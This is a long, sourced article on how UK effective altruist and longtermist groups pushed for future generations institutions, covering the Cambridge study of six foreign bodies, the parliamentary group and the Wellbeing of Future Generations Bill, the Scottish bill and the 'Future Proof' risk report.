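# How UK effective altruist and longtermist groups pushed for future generations institutions

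## The groups, their argument and the Cambridge study of other countries' institutions

From 2017, a loose network of researchers, students and campaigners tried to get the British state to give more weight to people not yet born. Many of them came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with the resources available. Many also held to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They usually asked for a future generations institution, meaning a public body or office (such as a commissioner or parliamentary committee) whose task is to bring the interests of future people into present decisions. Members of the network helped to set up a cross-party group in Parliament, supported a bill for a UK-wide law, and in 2021 published proposals for managing the most serious risks, including those from artificial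 intelligence (AI).

The longtermist argument starts from the number of people who may live in the future. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill set it out in a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), an essay collection from the donor-advice charity Longview Philanthropy. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years ahead of it, and future people will probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. If each of them counts as much as a person alive now, anything that shifts their prospects matters a great deal, most obviously disasters. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, commonly one that would kill at least 10% of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The political obstacle is short-termism, governments'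 tendency to favour effects that fall before the next election over later ones.

### The organisations, their money and their allies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. By its own account, it contributed to the early development of effective altruism, longtermism and the idea of existential risk. Elon Musk was among its funders, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

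The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is its Cambridge counterpart. The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded it in 2012, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a reference page on effective altruists' main discussion site. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that works directly with government. It was originally called Alpenglow, according to EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* and the Future of Life Institute's record of a $769,000 grant, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)*.

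The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave money to both centres. By June 2022 it had given CSER over $200,000 and CLTR over $2.8 million. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy, a foundation prominent in effective altruism, announced in *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* that it was giving CLTR £4 million over three years.

Many of the campaign's allies had no connection with these movements. Lord Bird, who introduced the bill, co-founded the *Big Issue*, the magazine sold by homeless people, and his chapter in *The Long View* is about poverty and the failures of the British welfare state. Environmental and democracy groups were also involved early. In April 2017, before the parliamentary group existed, the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development held a debate on whether the UK needed a commissioner for future generations, and wrote it up in *Giving Tomorrow's Citizens A Voice Today*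 (2017). These allies cared mainly about the environment and welfare, while the Cambridge and Oxford researchers cared mainly about catastrophe. One commissioner or committee could serve both purposes, which is probably why the alliance formed easily.

### Why governments neglect future people

Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan wrote the network's first plan for Westminster. They presented it at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk in 2016 and published it in the journal *Futures* in February 2018, as *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*.

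Jones and colleagues argue that governments will neglect catastrophic risks, especially unfamiliar ones from synthetic biology, geoengineering or AI, for two reasons. First, future people have no vote, so politicians have little reason to serve them. Second, preventing a catastrophe is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whoever pays. A country that spends heavily on stopping pandemics bears the full cost but gets a small share of the benefit, much of which goes to people who do not exist yet. Jones and colleagues also assume, without trying to prove it, that society regards the rights and interests of future people as important. They could find some support for this in British arguments over the national debt, in which politicians of both main parties spoke of living within one's means.

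A UK commissioner might make up for future generations' lack of a vote, but would do little about each country's incentive to leave the expense to others. Jones and colleagues admit in their conclusion that one country acting alone cannot solve the problem.

### Six institutions compared

Several parliaments and governments had already tried bodies of this kind, and Jones and colleagues compared six of them. They judged each body's success by whether it changed present decisions, improved public and political discussion of the long term, and lasted. They concede that "impact" is a vague measure for bodies with such different jobs.

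| Body and starting year | Position | Main powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Committee for the Future (1993) | Committee of 17 members of parliament | Research and advice | Became permanent in 2000 |
| Israel, Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Part of parliament | Opinions on bills, power to initiate bills, effective veto | Lapsed in 2006 |
| Scotland, Futures Forum (2005) | Company at arm's length from parliament | Research and events | Still running in 2018 |
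| Hungary, Commissioner for Future Generations (2008) | Independent office | Investigation of complaints, court cases, demands to halt damaging activity | Lost its separate office in 2012 |
| Singapore, Centre for Strategic Futures (2009) | Prime Minister's Office | Research and training | Still running in 2018 |
| Wales, Future Generations Commissioner (2016) | Independent office | Reviews and recommendations | Still running in 2026 |

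Finland comes out best in the study. Roughly every four years its government publishes a report on the country's future, the committee drafts parliament's response, and the government has tended to adopt what the committee proposes. Jones and colleagues attribute this success to the committee's cross-party origins and to its members being legislators. *Protecting the interests of future generations* (Anderson 2018), an account from outside effective altruism, is less favourable. It draws on a former vice-chair of the committee, who described a staff of three, a very limited budget, no role in scrutinising bills and a lack of interest among ambitious politicians. Anderson also asks whether the model would work elsewhere, because no single party has won a parliamentary majority in Finland since independence in 1917 and cross-party work is routine there.

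Singapore's centre teaches civil servants to plan around scenarios and to look for weak signals of rare, large events, a method well suited to catastrophic risk. But one party had governed Singapore for half a century, so its ministers were less prone to the electoral short-termism that such a body is supposed to correct. Scotland's forum organised more than 100 events between 2011 and 2016, but Jones and colleagues found it hard to assess how the events affected policy.

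Hungary's commissioner had much more power. The post went to a lawyer with environmental expertise, whose office took on over 200 substantive cases a year and won many of them. Anderson reports that in one case the commissioner defeated the Ministry of Defence in court over a planned military radar station. After the Fidesz party won the 2010 election and rewrote the constitution, it merged the post into that of a general commissioner for fundamental rights, leaving a deputy with fewer staff to look after future generations.

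Israel's commissioner could give opinions across 12 policy areas, initiate bills and, in effect, veto legislation. When the first five-year term ended, parliament appointed no successor, apparently because of money. Members also complained that the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work".

### The dilemma, and how far six cases support it

Jones and colleagues concluded from this that politicians soon remove bodies strong enough to protect future people, and that the bodies politicians tolerate may be too weak to do so. They chose to recommend what was feasible because they thought a small step was better than none and might make larger ones possible.

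The pattern in the table rests on two abolitions, and both have other explanations. In Hungary, Fidesz merged the commissioners for civil rights and for ethnic minorities into the new office at the same time, so the special powers of the future generations post cannot be the whole cause. Anderson suspects the abolition was a symptom of growing authoritarianism. In Israel, the mandate expired without parliament having to act. The strength of the Israeli body is also uncertain, because Anderson, following a report by the UN Secretary-General, lists only investigative and advisory powers.

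Weak institutions have also been abolished. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission advised ministers and often disagreed with them. It had no statutory independence, and the government abolished it in 2010. Jones and colleagues discuss this case and suspect that the commission's criticism contributed to the decision. John and MacAskill recount in *The Long View* that the US Congress shut its Office of Technology Assessment, a purely advisory research service, in 1995, although 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 study had rated its reports useful or very useful.

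There is also something odd about using survival as a test of success. A committee that never troubles anyone will pass it easily.

It seems safe to infer, more modestly, that any institution that does its job will at some point annoy a government, and will then need either legal protection or support from several parties. The more power it has, the more likely this is. Britain can offer little legal protection, because Parliament can repeal any statute it has passed. That leaves cross-party support, which is a reason to begin with a parliamentary group even if the supposed rule about strong institutions is wrong.

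### Seven recommendations

Jones and colleagues made seven proposals:

1. Form an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), an informal group of MPs and peers, on future generations.
2. Require the explanatory notes to every government bill to describe its long-term risks.
3. Bring research institutes and think tanks together in an expert advisory panel.
4. Write intergenerational rights into any British Bill of Rights.
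5. In the longer term, create a formal parliamentary committee on future generations.
6. Give any future generations institution an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology as well as environmental sustainability.
7. Mobilise civil society to build cross-party support.

The parliamentary group came first because it was easy to set up. By the authors' count, it needed only ten interested parliamentarians. The authors helped to create it, and it existed by October 2017, before their paper appeared in print.

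The paper is inconsistent about the formal committee. The summary on CSER's page for the article has a "Select Committee", while the full recommendation is for a Joint Committee, with members from both Houses. The detailed version is surely the intended one, because it expressly distinguishes the two types and takes as its model the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which checks every government bill against human rights. The proposed committee would check every bill against the interests of future generations and investigate how departments take account of them. *All parties for tomorrow* (2018), a sympathetic paper from the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, also describes a committee spanning both Houses.

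The technology mandate was the most distinctive item, because most earlier proposals for representing future people came out of environmental politics. Jones and colleagues overstate the case for it by saying that only Israel's commission had a mandate covering technological risk, since their own section on Finland notes that the committee there must cover the implications of technological development. None of the six had an explicit duty to consider human extinction. The nearest thing was a mention of genetic engineering in the notes to the Israeli law.

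Jones and colleagues rejected a bolder plan by the philosopher Rupert Read. He wanted a third house of Parliament made up of "Guardians", citizens chosen by lot like a jury, who could veto new laws that threatened the basic needs of future people and force a review of existing ones. They thought Read's plan unworkable because institutions with vetoes had not lasted, and they shared another critic's doubts about selection by lot. They also rejected an annual Commons debate as tokenism and a Royal Commission as too temporary.

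### Bolder designs

John and MacAskill drew the same lessons from Israel's and Hungary's institutions, but still wanted further reform in the long run. Their chapter of *The Long View*, "Longtermist Institutional Reform", argued that politicians are short-termist because they know too little about distant effects, care less about them, and face institutional pressures, especially elections, that reward quick and visible results. It proposed four reforms because no single one would address all these causes.

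They think three of the proposals are moderate enough for governments to adopt immediately. Independent research institutes inside the state would report on long-term trends. A permanent citizens' assembly of 50 to 250 people, chosen by lot and serving for about two years, would give non-binding advice on behalf of future generations. Legislators would have to publish a "posterity impact assessment" for any proposed law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. This resembles the Cambridge idea of a note on long-term risks, but one version would also make legislators pay an insurance premium against the damage they expect a law to do.

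The radical proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. Every law would need the house's consent. Its members would be ordinary citizens and experts chosen at random, and their pensions would depend on how the house's decisions had turned out decades later, perhaps as judged by their successors.

This upper house has the two features that Jones and colleagues disliked in Read's Guardians, a veto and selection by lot. John and MacAskill see selection by lot as an advantage because members wouldn't have to worry about elections. The disagreement over the veto is largely about timing, since John and MacAskill call the upper house speculative and place it decades or centuries away. The pension scheme also has a weakness. Members must live to collect the reward, so it covers only a few decades of consequences, while the longtermist argument is about thousands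 of years. John and MacAskill's solution, which is unlike anything a country has tried, is for the members of each house to judge the previous house, knowing that the next will judge them.

### Can anyone represent people who do not exist?

*Enfranchising the future*, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey's review of the academic literature, sets out an objection to all these schemes from the theory of representation. On the traditional account, representatives must be authorised by the people they represent or answer to them afterwards, and must act in their interests. Unborn people cannot appoint or dismiss anyone. Their interests are hard to know and will conflict, both between generations and within them. A person who claims to speak for them can therefore promote a private agenda, and nobody is in a position to object.

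Anderson notes that Hungary's deputy commissioner took up the issue of using human embryos and fetal tissue in product testing. The practical worry is that other office-holders might decide that future generations need faster economic growth, stronger national security or tighter abortion laws.

Defenders reply that representation does not always need an election. A court or other audience can accept someone as speaking for absent people, as the Supreme Court of the Philippines did when it let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of future generations. Some interests, such as physical needs and basic rights, can also be predicted without a vote.

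That reply is strongest for catastrophes, since hardly anyone disputes that future people have an interest in not dying in a pandemic. It is weaker for an office with a broad remit over well-being, because its holder has to choose between goods that future people may rank quite differently. A representative with a veto also needs much more authorisation than an adviser, who needs little because elected politicians still make the decision. This is a reason for modest powers that does not depend on what happened in Israel or Hungary.

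### Wales since 2018

The Welsh commissioner had not been in office long enough for Jones and colleagues to judge. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created the post, set seven well-being goals and requires public bodies to publish objectives for meeting them. Welsh politicians put this arrangement into law after seeing the UK government abolish the Sustainable Development Commission.

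The Welsh commissioner's office is still operating, under Derek Walker. Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) reports 55 public bodies under the Act, up from 44 at the time of the Cambridge study. The office has also survived a change of government, and Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) sets a date for the new Welsh Government to respond to its recommendations. The Cambridge study found no sign that catastrophic or existential risks were getting attention in Wales. The latest annual report does have a chapter on AI, and the commissioner has called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales.

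The effect on decisions is harder to see. The commissioner's own report, *A Year of Impact, Powering Change*, counts 492 occasions of expert advice and says that more than half the recommendations in a 2025 report were accepted or adopted. Those figures measure activity and agreement, and outside reviewers are less satisfied. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, writing for Audit Wales, concluded that the Act was not driving the system-wide change intended, and Audit Wales found that some public bodies gave it little or no explicit consideration. In March 2026 a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reached a similar conclusion. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports that the committee found slow implementation, low public awareness, and public bodies that still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking.

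Jones and colleagues had listed the Welsh commissioner's recommendations as binding. If they were binding in practice, the commissioner would be a strong institution that survived, and so a counterexample to their dilemma. But the Senedd committee found that the Act lacks the power to hold public bodies to account, and it wants the government to reform the Act before the 2030 election.

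## The parliamentary group and the campaign for a Future Generations Act

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) was an easy place to start gathering the cross-party support that the Cambridge researchers wanted. Parliament keeps a register of these groups but gives them no powers or money. In the more active ones, a secretariat does most of the work. Its outside staff, paid by charities or companies, organise events, keep the membership list and do research.

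### From students to paid staff

Cambridge students set up the APPG for Future Generations in October 2017 with help from CSER. Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP, was its first chair, and the other officers were Bambos Charalambous, Cheryl Gillan and CSER's co-founder Martin Rees, a member of the Lords. Seventeen other MPs and peers had joined Zeichner by the group's launch in Parliament on 22 January 2018, according to CSER (2018). When it announced its support for the group, CSER had said that better discussion of future generations would also mean better discussion of existential risk.

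Students and volunteers ran the group for its first year and a half. By March 2019 it had 23 members, and its occasional events drew many outside guests but few parliamentarians. Grants then paid for two part-time staff, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon. According to the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*, Hilton had spent five years as a civil servant, partly on nuclear safety and financial stability, and had founded Effective Altruism London. Baylon specialised in cybersecurity and foresight, the systematic study of possible futures. Natasha Brian joined them full time in spring 2020.

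The APPG for Future Generations was a small operation. It put its costs at about £38,000 for the fifteen months to May 2020, which paid for four days a week of Hilton's time and one of Baylon's. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, put the cost of the next thirteen months at £63,500, or roughly 1.7 full-time staff. The money came from funders in or close to effective altruism: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $250,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $60,000, according to EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

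The secretariat said that it kept its funders at a distance, set the agenda with the parliamentary members, and looked for donors who were keen on that agenda. There is no reason to doubt this, but donors can also influence an agenda without giving instructions, by funding people who already share their priorities.

### Working through members

An APPG cannot change a law, so the secretariat worked through members who could speak, sign and vote. Hilton compared the job to being a personal assistant who also sets the direction. When the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse wanted a Commons debate on "global human security", the idea that national security should cover global and future threats to people, the staff helped with the application. They then drafted speaking notes and a newspaper article for Hobhouse, briefed other members and contacted the minister's office. In May 2021 they supplied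 some of the wording for another Hobhouse speech, which called for a Future Generations Act. With the School of International Futures, they also piloted FutureCheck, a scheme in which citizens examined proposed laws for long-term effects and suggested questions and amendments to parliamentarians.

The secretariat measured its progress partly by how often speakers in Parliament used the phrase "future generations". By 2021 they used it 3.6 times as often as in 2013. Brian and Hilton accept that some of the increase came from their own briefings, so it is weak evidence that the idea was spreading by itself.

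Membership rose to 75 in April 2020 and 108 in June 2021. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* recommends the group to donors partly because of this growth, and describes it as one of the largest in Parliament. But joining takes a parliamentarian very little effort. The median event in 2021 attracted 13 parliamentarians, and the staff considered only seven MPs highly engaged. Only 29 members were Conservatives, although the party had a large majority in the Commons.

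Campaigns took up about 35% of the APPG's staff time in 2020–21, and most of that went on the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. This work made the APPG much like a lobby group, though Brian and Hilton write that it was not one because it gave non-partisan support to any parliamentarian who cared about the future.

### What the Bill would have done

Lord Bird already had plans for the Bill when the paid staff arrived. He and his team at the *Big Issue* led the campaign, called Today for Tomorrow, and the secretariat helped with strategy and drafting. The APPG's members agreed at an annual general meeting to officially support the campaign, as the group's chair reported in PoliticsHome's *We must look to the long-term*.

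Bird first introduced the Bill in October 2019, but the general election that December stopped it, and he began again in January 2020. The long title in the official record kept by UK Parliament (2020), together with a House of Lords Library summary, shows what the second version contained:

- Public bodies would have had to set objectives for the country's environmental, social, economic and cultural wellbeing, and meet them. The government would have published indicators of progress.
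- Every proposed change in public spending, tax or policy would have needed a "future generations impact assessment".
- Public bodies would have had to account for what they spent on prevention, and to consider the wellbeing goals when they bought goods and services.
- A UK commissioner would have acted as guardian of future people's interests.
- A joint committee of both Houses would have dealt with future generations in Parliament.
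- Certain companies would have had to state in their directors' reports how their activities affected the wellbeing goals.

The joint committee came directly from the Cambridge study's list, and most of the rest of the bill followed the Welsh Act. The long title did not mention catastrophic risk, the subject that had led CSER to take up the issue.

In some respects the Bill went further than the Welsh Act. Baroness Andrews, a Labour peer who supported it, pointed to the duties on government departments and the private sector. She thought the most radical change was to let the commissioner investigate and go to court, and to give the public a right to legal remedies too. The campaign opened by asking for an institution of this strength, although Jones and colleagues had warned that politicians would not tolerate one.

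### The government's refusal and the supporters' reply

The Lords debated the Bill on 13 March 2020, ten days before the first coronavirus lockdown. *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2020), Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, contains the speeches. Bird spoke about poverty, arguing that all parties had passed well-meant laws that did harm decades later. He said Margaret Thatcher's government closed the asylums without providing the community care it had promised, and some of the people who needed it ended up on the streets. He also said Harold Wilson's government protected tenants in the Rent Act 1965, after which landlords sold up and poor people crowded into social housing, until only the most desperate could get in. Bird thought a body charged with looking ahead would have foreseen the harm of closing the asylums.

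That view is hopeful about what such a body can foresee. Lord True, the Cabinet Office minister who replied to the debate, took up the sociologist Lord Giddens's point that people anticipate some risks and miss others. True added that a system that is too rigid can also lose opportunities.

True was sympathetic but would not support the Bill "as it stands". He disliked its breadth and did not want a new public body with new duties. He was also uneasy about the weight it put on one commissioner, the scope for court action and the effect on companies. He argued that the government was already looking ahead, citing its target of net zero emissions by 2050, its commitment to the UN's sustainability goals and a coming review of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging the costs and benefits of public spending.

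The government gave a similar answer in 2021. After Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate policy breached the rights of future generations, the APPG organised a letter about the ruling to the Attorney General from Bird, the Conservative MP Simon Fell and 15 other MPs. According to Brian and Hilton, the Attorney General's office replied with concerns about the Bill, suggested that existing mechanisms were enough and emphasised the government's climate policies.

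Andrews had predicted this argument before True spoke. She expected the minister to accept the Bill in principle but doubt that it was necessary, and she warned that officials would be tempted to audit their existing work and call it sufficient. Hobhouse later made the supporters' case by arguing that the pandemic had shown that prevention mattered even more than crisis management.

The supporters had the better of the argument over whether existing mechanisms were enough. True had himself chaired a Lords committee on fairness between generations, and Labour's Lord Collins drew on its report to argue that successive governments had failed to plan on a generational timescale.

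The objection that the Bill was too broad was stronger. Later findings by the auditors and the Senedd committee in Wales support it, since a general duty to consider wellbeing can leave budgets and habits largely unchanged. Andrews knew that the Welsh commissioner lacked the powers to do many of the things she wanted. Her remedy was a tougher law, which the government did not want.

### The redraft and what became of it

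Bird ended the debate by inviting ministers to choose the parts of the Bill they wanted. The secretariat then helped steer a redraft that it hoped would appeal more to a largely Conservative Parliament. It also introduced Fell to the campaign's manager.

According to UK Parliament (2022), the new version replaced the single commissioner with a commission. It would have required a minister in each department to promote the interests of future generations, and the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster of the public finances, to consider those interests in its work. It also provided for a "futures and forecasting report". The long title still mentioned the joint committee but no longer mentioned the duty on companies. In May 2021, Hobhouse said that the government would also publish a national risk assessment looking 25 years ahead after every general election. This was much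 closer to the Cambridge researchers' concerns than anything in the 2020 long title.

The redraft addressed some of True's complaints by spreading the commissioner's job among several people and giving more of the work to existing bodies. But it still created a new public body and new duties, both of which he had objected to.

The campaign was good at getting attention but won fewer firm commitments. During a "Wellbeing Week" in January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties took part in five-minute sessions with young supporters of the Bill. Brian and Hilton also count 266 media pieces about *Facing our Future*, a campaign report on public support for long-term thinking. After Wellbeing Week, only 16 parliamentarians signed a letter asking the Prime Minister to introduce the Bill.

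The new version did far better in Parliament than the old one. It came first in the Lords ballot for private members' bills (bills that do not come from the government), and so got early debating time. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2021) reproduces the second reading debate of 25 June 2021, in which only three peers spoke against the bill, by Brian and Hilton's count. It had its third reading in the Lords on 4 February 2022, according to *Wellbeing of Future Generations*, a page from the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD). Four days later it reached the Commons, sponsored by Fell, who had taken up his own Commons version in June 2021. Neither bill became law.

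| Introduced by Bird | Furthest stage | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First reading in the Lords | Stopped by the general election |
| January 2020 | Committee stage in the Lords | Lapsed with the session in 2021 |
| May 2021 | Passed the Lords, reached the Commons in February 2022 | Lapsed with the session in 2022 |
| 2022–23 session | First reading in the Lords | Lapsed with the session |

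Passing the Lords was an achievement, but it did not bring an Act very near. Private members' bills rarely become law, and one that reaches the Commons late in the session has little chance without the government's help. Brian and Hilton describe such bills as mostly campaigning devices. In October 2021, while the Bill was still in the Lords, they recommended that the APPG put less effort into it and look for smaller changes in the same direction.

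### The Scottish promise

The group seemed to have more success in Scotland. Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP, became interested in the Bill after one of the APPG's events and wanted a Scottish version. The secretariat put her in touch with Sophie Howe, then the Welsh commissioner, and helped draft a resolution, which the SNP's conference passed by a large majority in November 2020. The secretariat then brought Whitford together with charities including Oxfam Scotland and Carnegie UK, hoping to get the idea into the party's manifesto.

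The SNP manifesto included the proposal under a new name, promising a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill, which would oblige public bodies to consider the long-term consequences of their decisions. Brian and Hilton attribute the new name to the charities, most of which preferred the language of sustainable development. The manifesto came out in April 2021, before the Scottish election in May. Brian and Hilton mistakenly date it to April 2020, but the resolution behind it did not pass until November 2020.

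The manifesto passage that Brian and Hilton quote promises a duty on public bodies but does not mention a commissioner. The plan for a commissioner came later, when the Scottish Greens joined the government and one of their ministers, Patrick Harvie, took on the task of appointing one.

No appointment followed. The government consulted on a bill in 2023 and then dropped it, according to *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill*, a report by the Edinburgh news site NEN. Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, had already proposed her own bill in December 2022, and she introduced it on 27 March 2025. *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill*, a briefing for members (Cook, 2025), describes its two main parts: a duty on public bodies and a Future Generations Commissioner. Public bodies would have had to have "due regard" to wellbeing and sustainable development, both of which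 the bill defined, according to the Scottish Parliament's committee report (2025). The commissioner would have issued guidance and carried out investigations.

STV News' *MSP 'deeply disappointed' over lack of support for wellbeing Bill* reported that more than 100 organisations had written in support of such proposals and that ministers had promised legislation in successive annual programmes. The government still opposed Boyack's bill, and the committee that examined it declined to endorse it. Scottish Parliament TV's *Stage 1 Debate* (2026) dates the chamber's vote on the bill's general principles to 22 January 2026, and the Scottish Parliament records 25 votes for and 91 against.

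The SNP could fairly point out that the promise Brian and Hilton quoted did not include a commissioner. But it did include the duty on public bodies, which was defeated in the same vote. Brian and Hilton had counted the Scottish commitment as one of their two significant policy successes of 2020–21, but it was only a sentence in the SNP's manifesto, and the party changed its mind.

### Lapse and return

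By the time of the Scottish vote, the APPG had collapsed and come back. Hilton, posting as weeatquince (2025), describes how this happened in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. Money ran short at the start of 2021 and he cut his hours to about a day a week, leaving Brian, the most junior of the three, as the only full-time employee. Brian resigned in March 2022 and Baylon took over. By the end of that year she was running the group alone.

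The most obvious loss was the inquiry into long-term policymaking, the secretariat's main research project from its first year. Former heads of the Civil Service gave evidence, as did the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the Nobel laureate economist Angus Deaton, and Michael Marmot, who led a well-known review of health inequality. The staff planned to publish the report in early 2021 but extended the inquiry to hear more speakers. The delay held up everything they meant to base on the report, including a Commons debate and a meeting with the Cabinet Office. The report had still not come out by December 2025, when the near-final draft was out of date and Baylon was planning to rewrite it.

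Under Baylon the group turned towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. It published scenarios for Ukraine in 2040, and it counts among its results a cross-party association on foresight in the Ukrainian parliament, founded in May 2022. The staff were probably setting most of the agenda, since it changed so much when they changed, although the secretariat had always maintained that members helped to set it. Hilton thought it possible that effective altruist donors had for a while paid for work that did not closely match their interests, and that he could have warned them more clearly.

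Baylon stepped away from the work in early 2024 because of family circumstances, and there was no steady funding to hire a replacement. The APPG lost its registration in March. It had listed 108 parliamentarians in 2021, so its lapse in the absence of one employee suggests that few of them felt responsible for it. It had no staff for more than a year.

Baylon began to rebuild the group in mid-2025. By November it was back on the register with new officers and was holding events. In December it held a joint event with the Ukrainian association, whose co-chairs organised a discussion of a draft Green Paper on Ukraine's future policy in February 2026, according to *Research Service Contributed to the Discussion of the Green Paper* (Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine, 2026).

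A related parliamentary group has its secretariat at SOAS University of London and involves young people in parliamentary panels, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intergenerational Inquiry APPG*. The Bill has not returned to debate. Parallel Parliament's *Bill Debates*, which lists Bird's contributions, includes no debate on future generations after the 2021–22 session. Its latest entry is for a 2026 Act on child poverty.

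## What the "Future Proof" report proposed

In June 2021, about three weeks before the Lords debated the redrafted Bill, CLTR published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a plan written mainly for ministers and officials. The report made 19 recommendations for the following twelve months on extreme risks, its term for global catastrophic and existential risks together.

Toby Ord was a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute. In his book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Angus Mercer, CLTR's chief executive, had been a policy adviser in the Department for International Development, and Sophie Dannreuther, its director, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office.

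Eight specialists contributed sections. Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett, all from the Future of Humanity Institute, covered biosecurity. Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI covered AI. Haydn Belfield of CSER covered research funding, and Sam Hilton of the APPG's secretariat covered risk management. Wera Hobhouse and Martin Rees, who had both worked with the APPG, endorsed the report, as did the former ministers Oliver Letwin and Des Browne.

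### Preparedness as insurance

Ord and his co-authors thought Covid-19 had created an opening for reform like the one at the end of the war in 1945, after which Britain founded the NHS. They expected that opening to close as the public's willingness to prepare faded, much as immunity does after an infection. The timing also suited them because a spending review was coming and the government's Integrated Review of security and foreign policy had just promised a national resilience strategy.

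"Future Proof" presented its plan as an insurance policy. It argued that Covid-19 had cost Britain over £300 billion in 2020 alone, while tens of millions of pounds would pay for a great deal of preparation. The £300 billion is the rise in the official forecast of the 2020–21 deficit, from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion in November. It is a rough measure of harm because it leaves out the deaths and counts money that the state borrowed and passed on to households.

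This argument doesn't depend on longtermism, because someone who cares only about people alive today also has good reason to pay for protection against the next pandemic. That may be why none of the 19 recommendations would create a commissioner or committee to speak for future people. The bodies that Ord and colleagues proposed would manage extreme risks to present and future people alike.

The proposal closest to the Bill was a legal duty on each new government to confirm its long-term vision and strategy, including its plans for extreme risks. Annual reviews, performance indicators, a designated minister and a select committee would hold the government to it. The plan concentrates on catastrophes, so it avoids most of the difficulty about who can represent the unborn. It also leaves out much of what Lord Bird cared about, such as housing and the closure of asylums, which a Chief Risk Officer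 would have no reason to examine.

### What the official assessment missed

The government keeps an internal assessment of the main risks facing the UK, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a National Risk Register. Ord and colleagues thought Britain was reasonably good at identifying risks compared with other countries, but that the internal assessment tended to leave out future and low-probability risks. They also thought its "reasonable worst-case scenario" was unclear and that the assessment lacked a robust test of whether existing safeguards would work.

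"Future Proof" used Covid-19 as its main example. The latest public risk register had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might cause "up to 100 fatalities". Officials planned mostly for influenza, and even their influenza strategy included no plan for a lockdown.

The example is damning, but it supports some parts of the diagnosis better than others. The register included new diseases, so nobody had dismissed them as too unlikely to list, but officials had underestimated the deaths by a factor of more than 1,000. That error is a good reason to have outside experts check the figures. It is weaker evidence about risks without any precedent, for which the experts would also have little information.

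The other problem was responsibility. Even when officials identified a risk correctly, little seemed to make departments plan for it or act on new research.

### Three lines of defence

"Future Proof" proposed a model that many companies use, in which one unit is responsible for a risk, a second oversees how it is managed and a third audits both independently. Ord and colleagues illustrated the model with the example of a threat to the electricity grid.

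The first line would be a small unit in the responsible department. For example, an Electrical Grid Risk Unit in the business department, with two to six civil servants, would prepare for solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks. It would belong fully to the department, whose minister would answer for the risk. An initial assessment suggested eight new units of this kind across government.

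A new Office of Risk Management would form the second line and check that the unit's plans were good enough. Its head, the Chief Risk Officer, would be a specialist who could assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their response. The Office would ideally grow out of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team for emergencies. It would also assess the country's vulnerability to each threat, considering how strong existing safeguards were and how fast the threat would develop.

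The third line, a National Extreme Risks Institute, would be independent of government and answer to Parliament. Its staff would have security clearance, so they could see confidential plans and "red-team" them, or look for weaknesses as an adversary would. They would point out risks that no minister was clearly responsible for, and publish a major report alongside each National Security Risk Assessment and spending review. The Chief Risk Officer's team would have to implement the Institute's recommendations.

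"Future Proof" proposed that an endowment should ideally fund the Institute, to protect it from future spending cuts. This was a sensible precaution, since Israel's commission for future generations had lapsed, apparently because of money. An endowment wouldn't stop a government with a majority from abolishing the Institute.

An Oversight Committee, chaired by either the Institute's head or a parliamentarian, would bring the three lines together. The Chief Risk Officer would report to both the chair and a senior civil servant, such as a department's permanent secretary.

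One worry about the model is that it might create a specialist body cut off from the rest of government. Ord and his co-authors replied that the problem was less a lack of coordination than a lack of clear accountability. They argued that without a Chief Risk Officer, the government would keep setting risk aside for more urgent business, and that without the other lines, nobody would make departments plan. The Oversight Committee would handle coordination. As a lighter option, the third line could go to the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, though it would lack the Institute's expertise.

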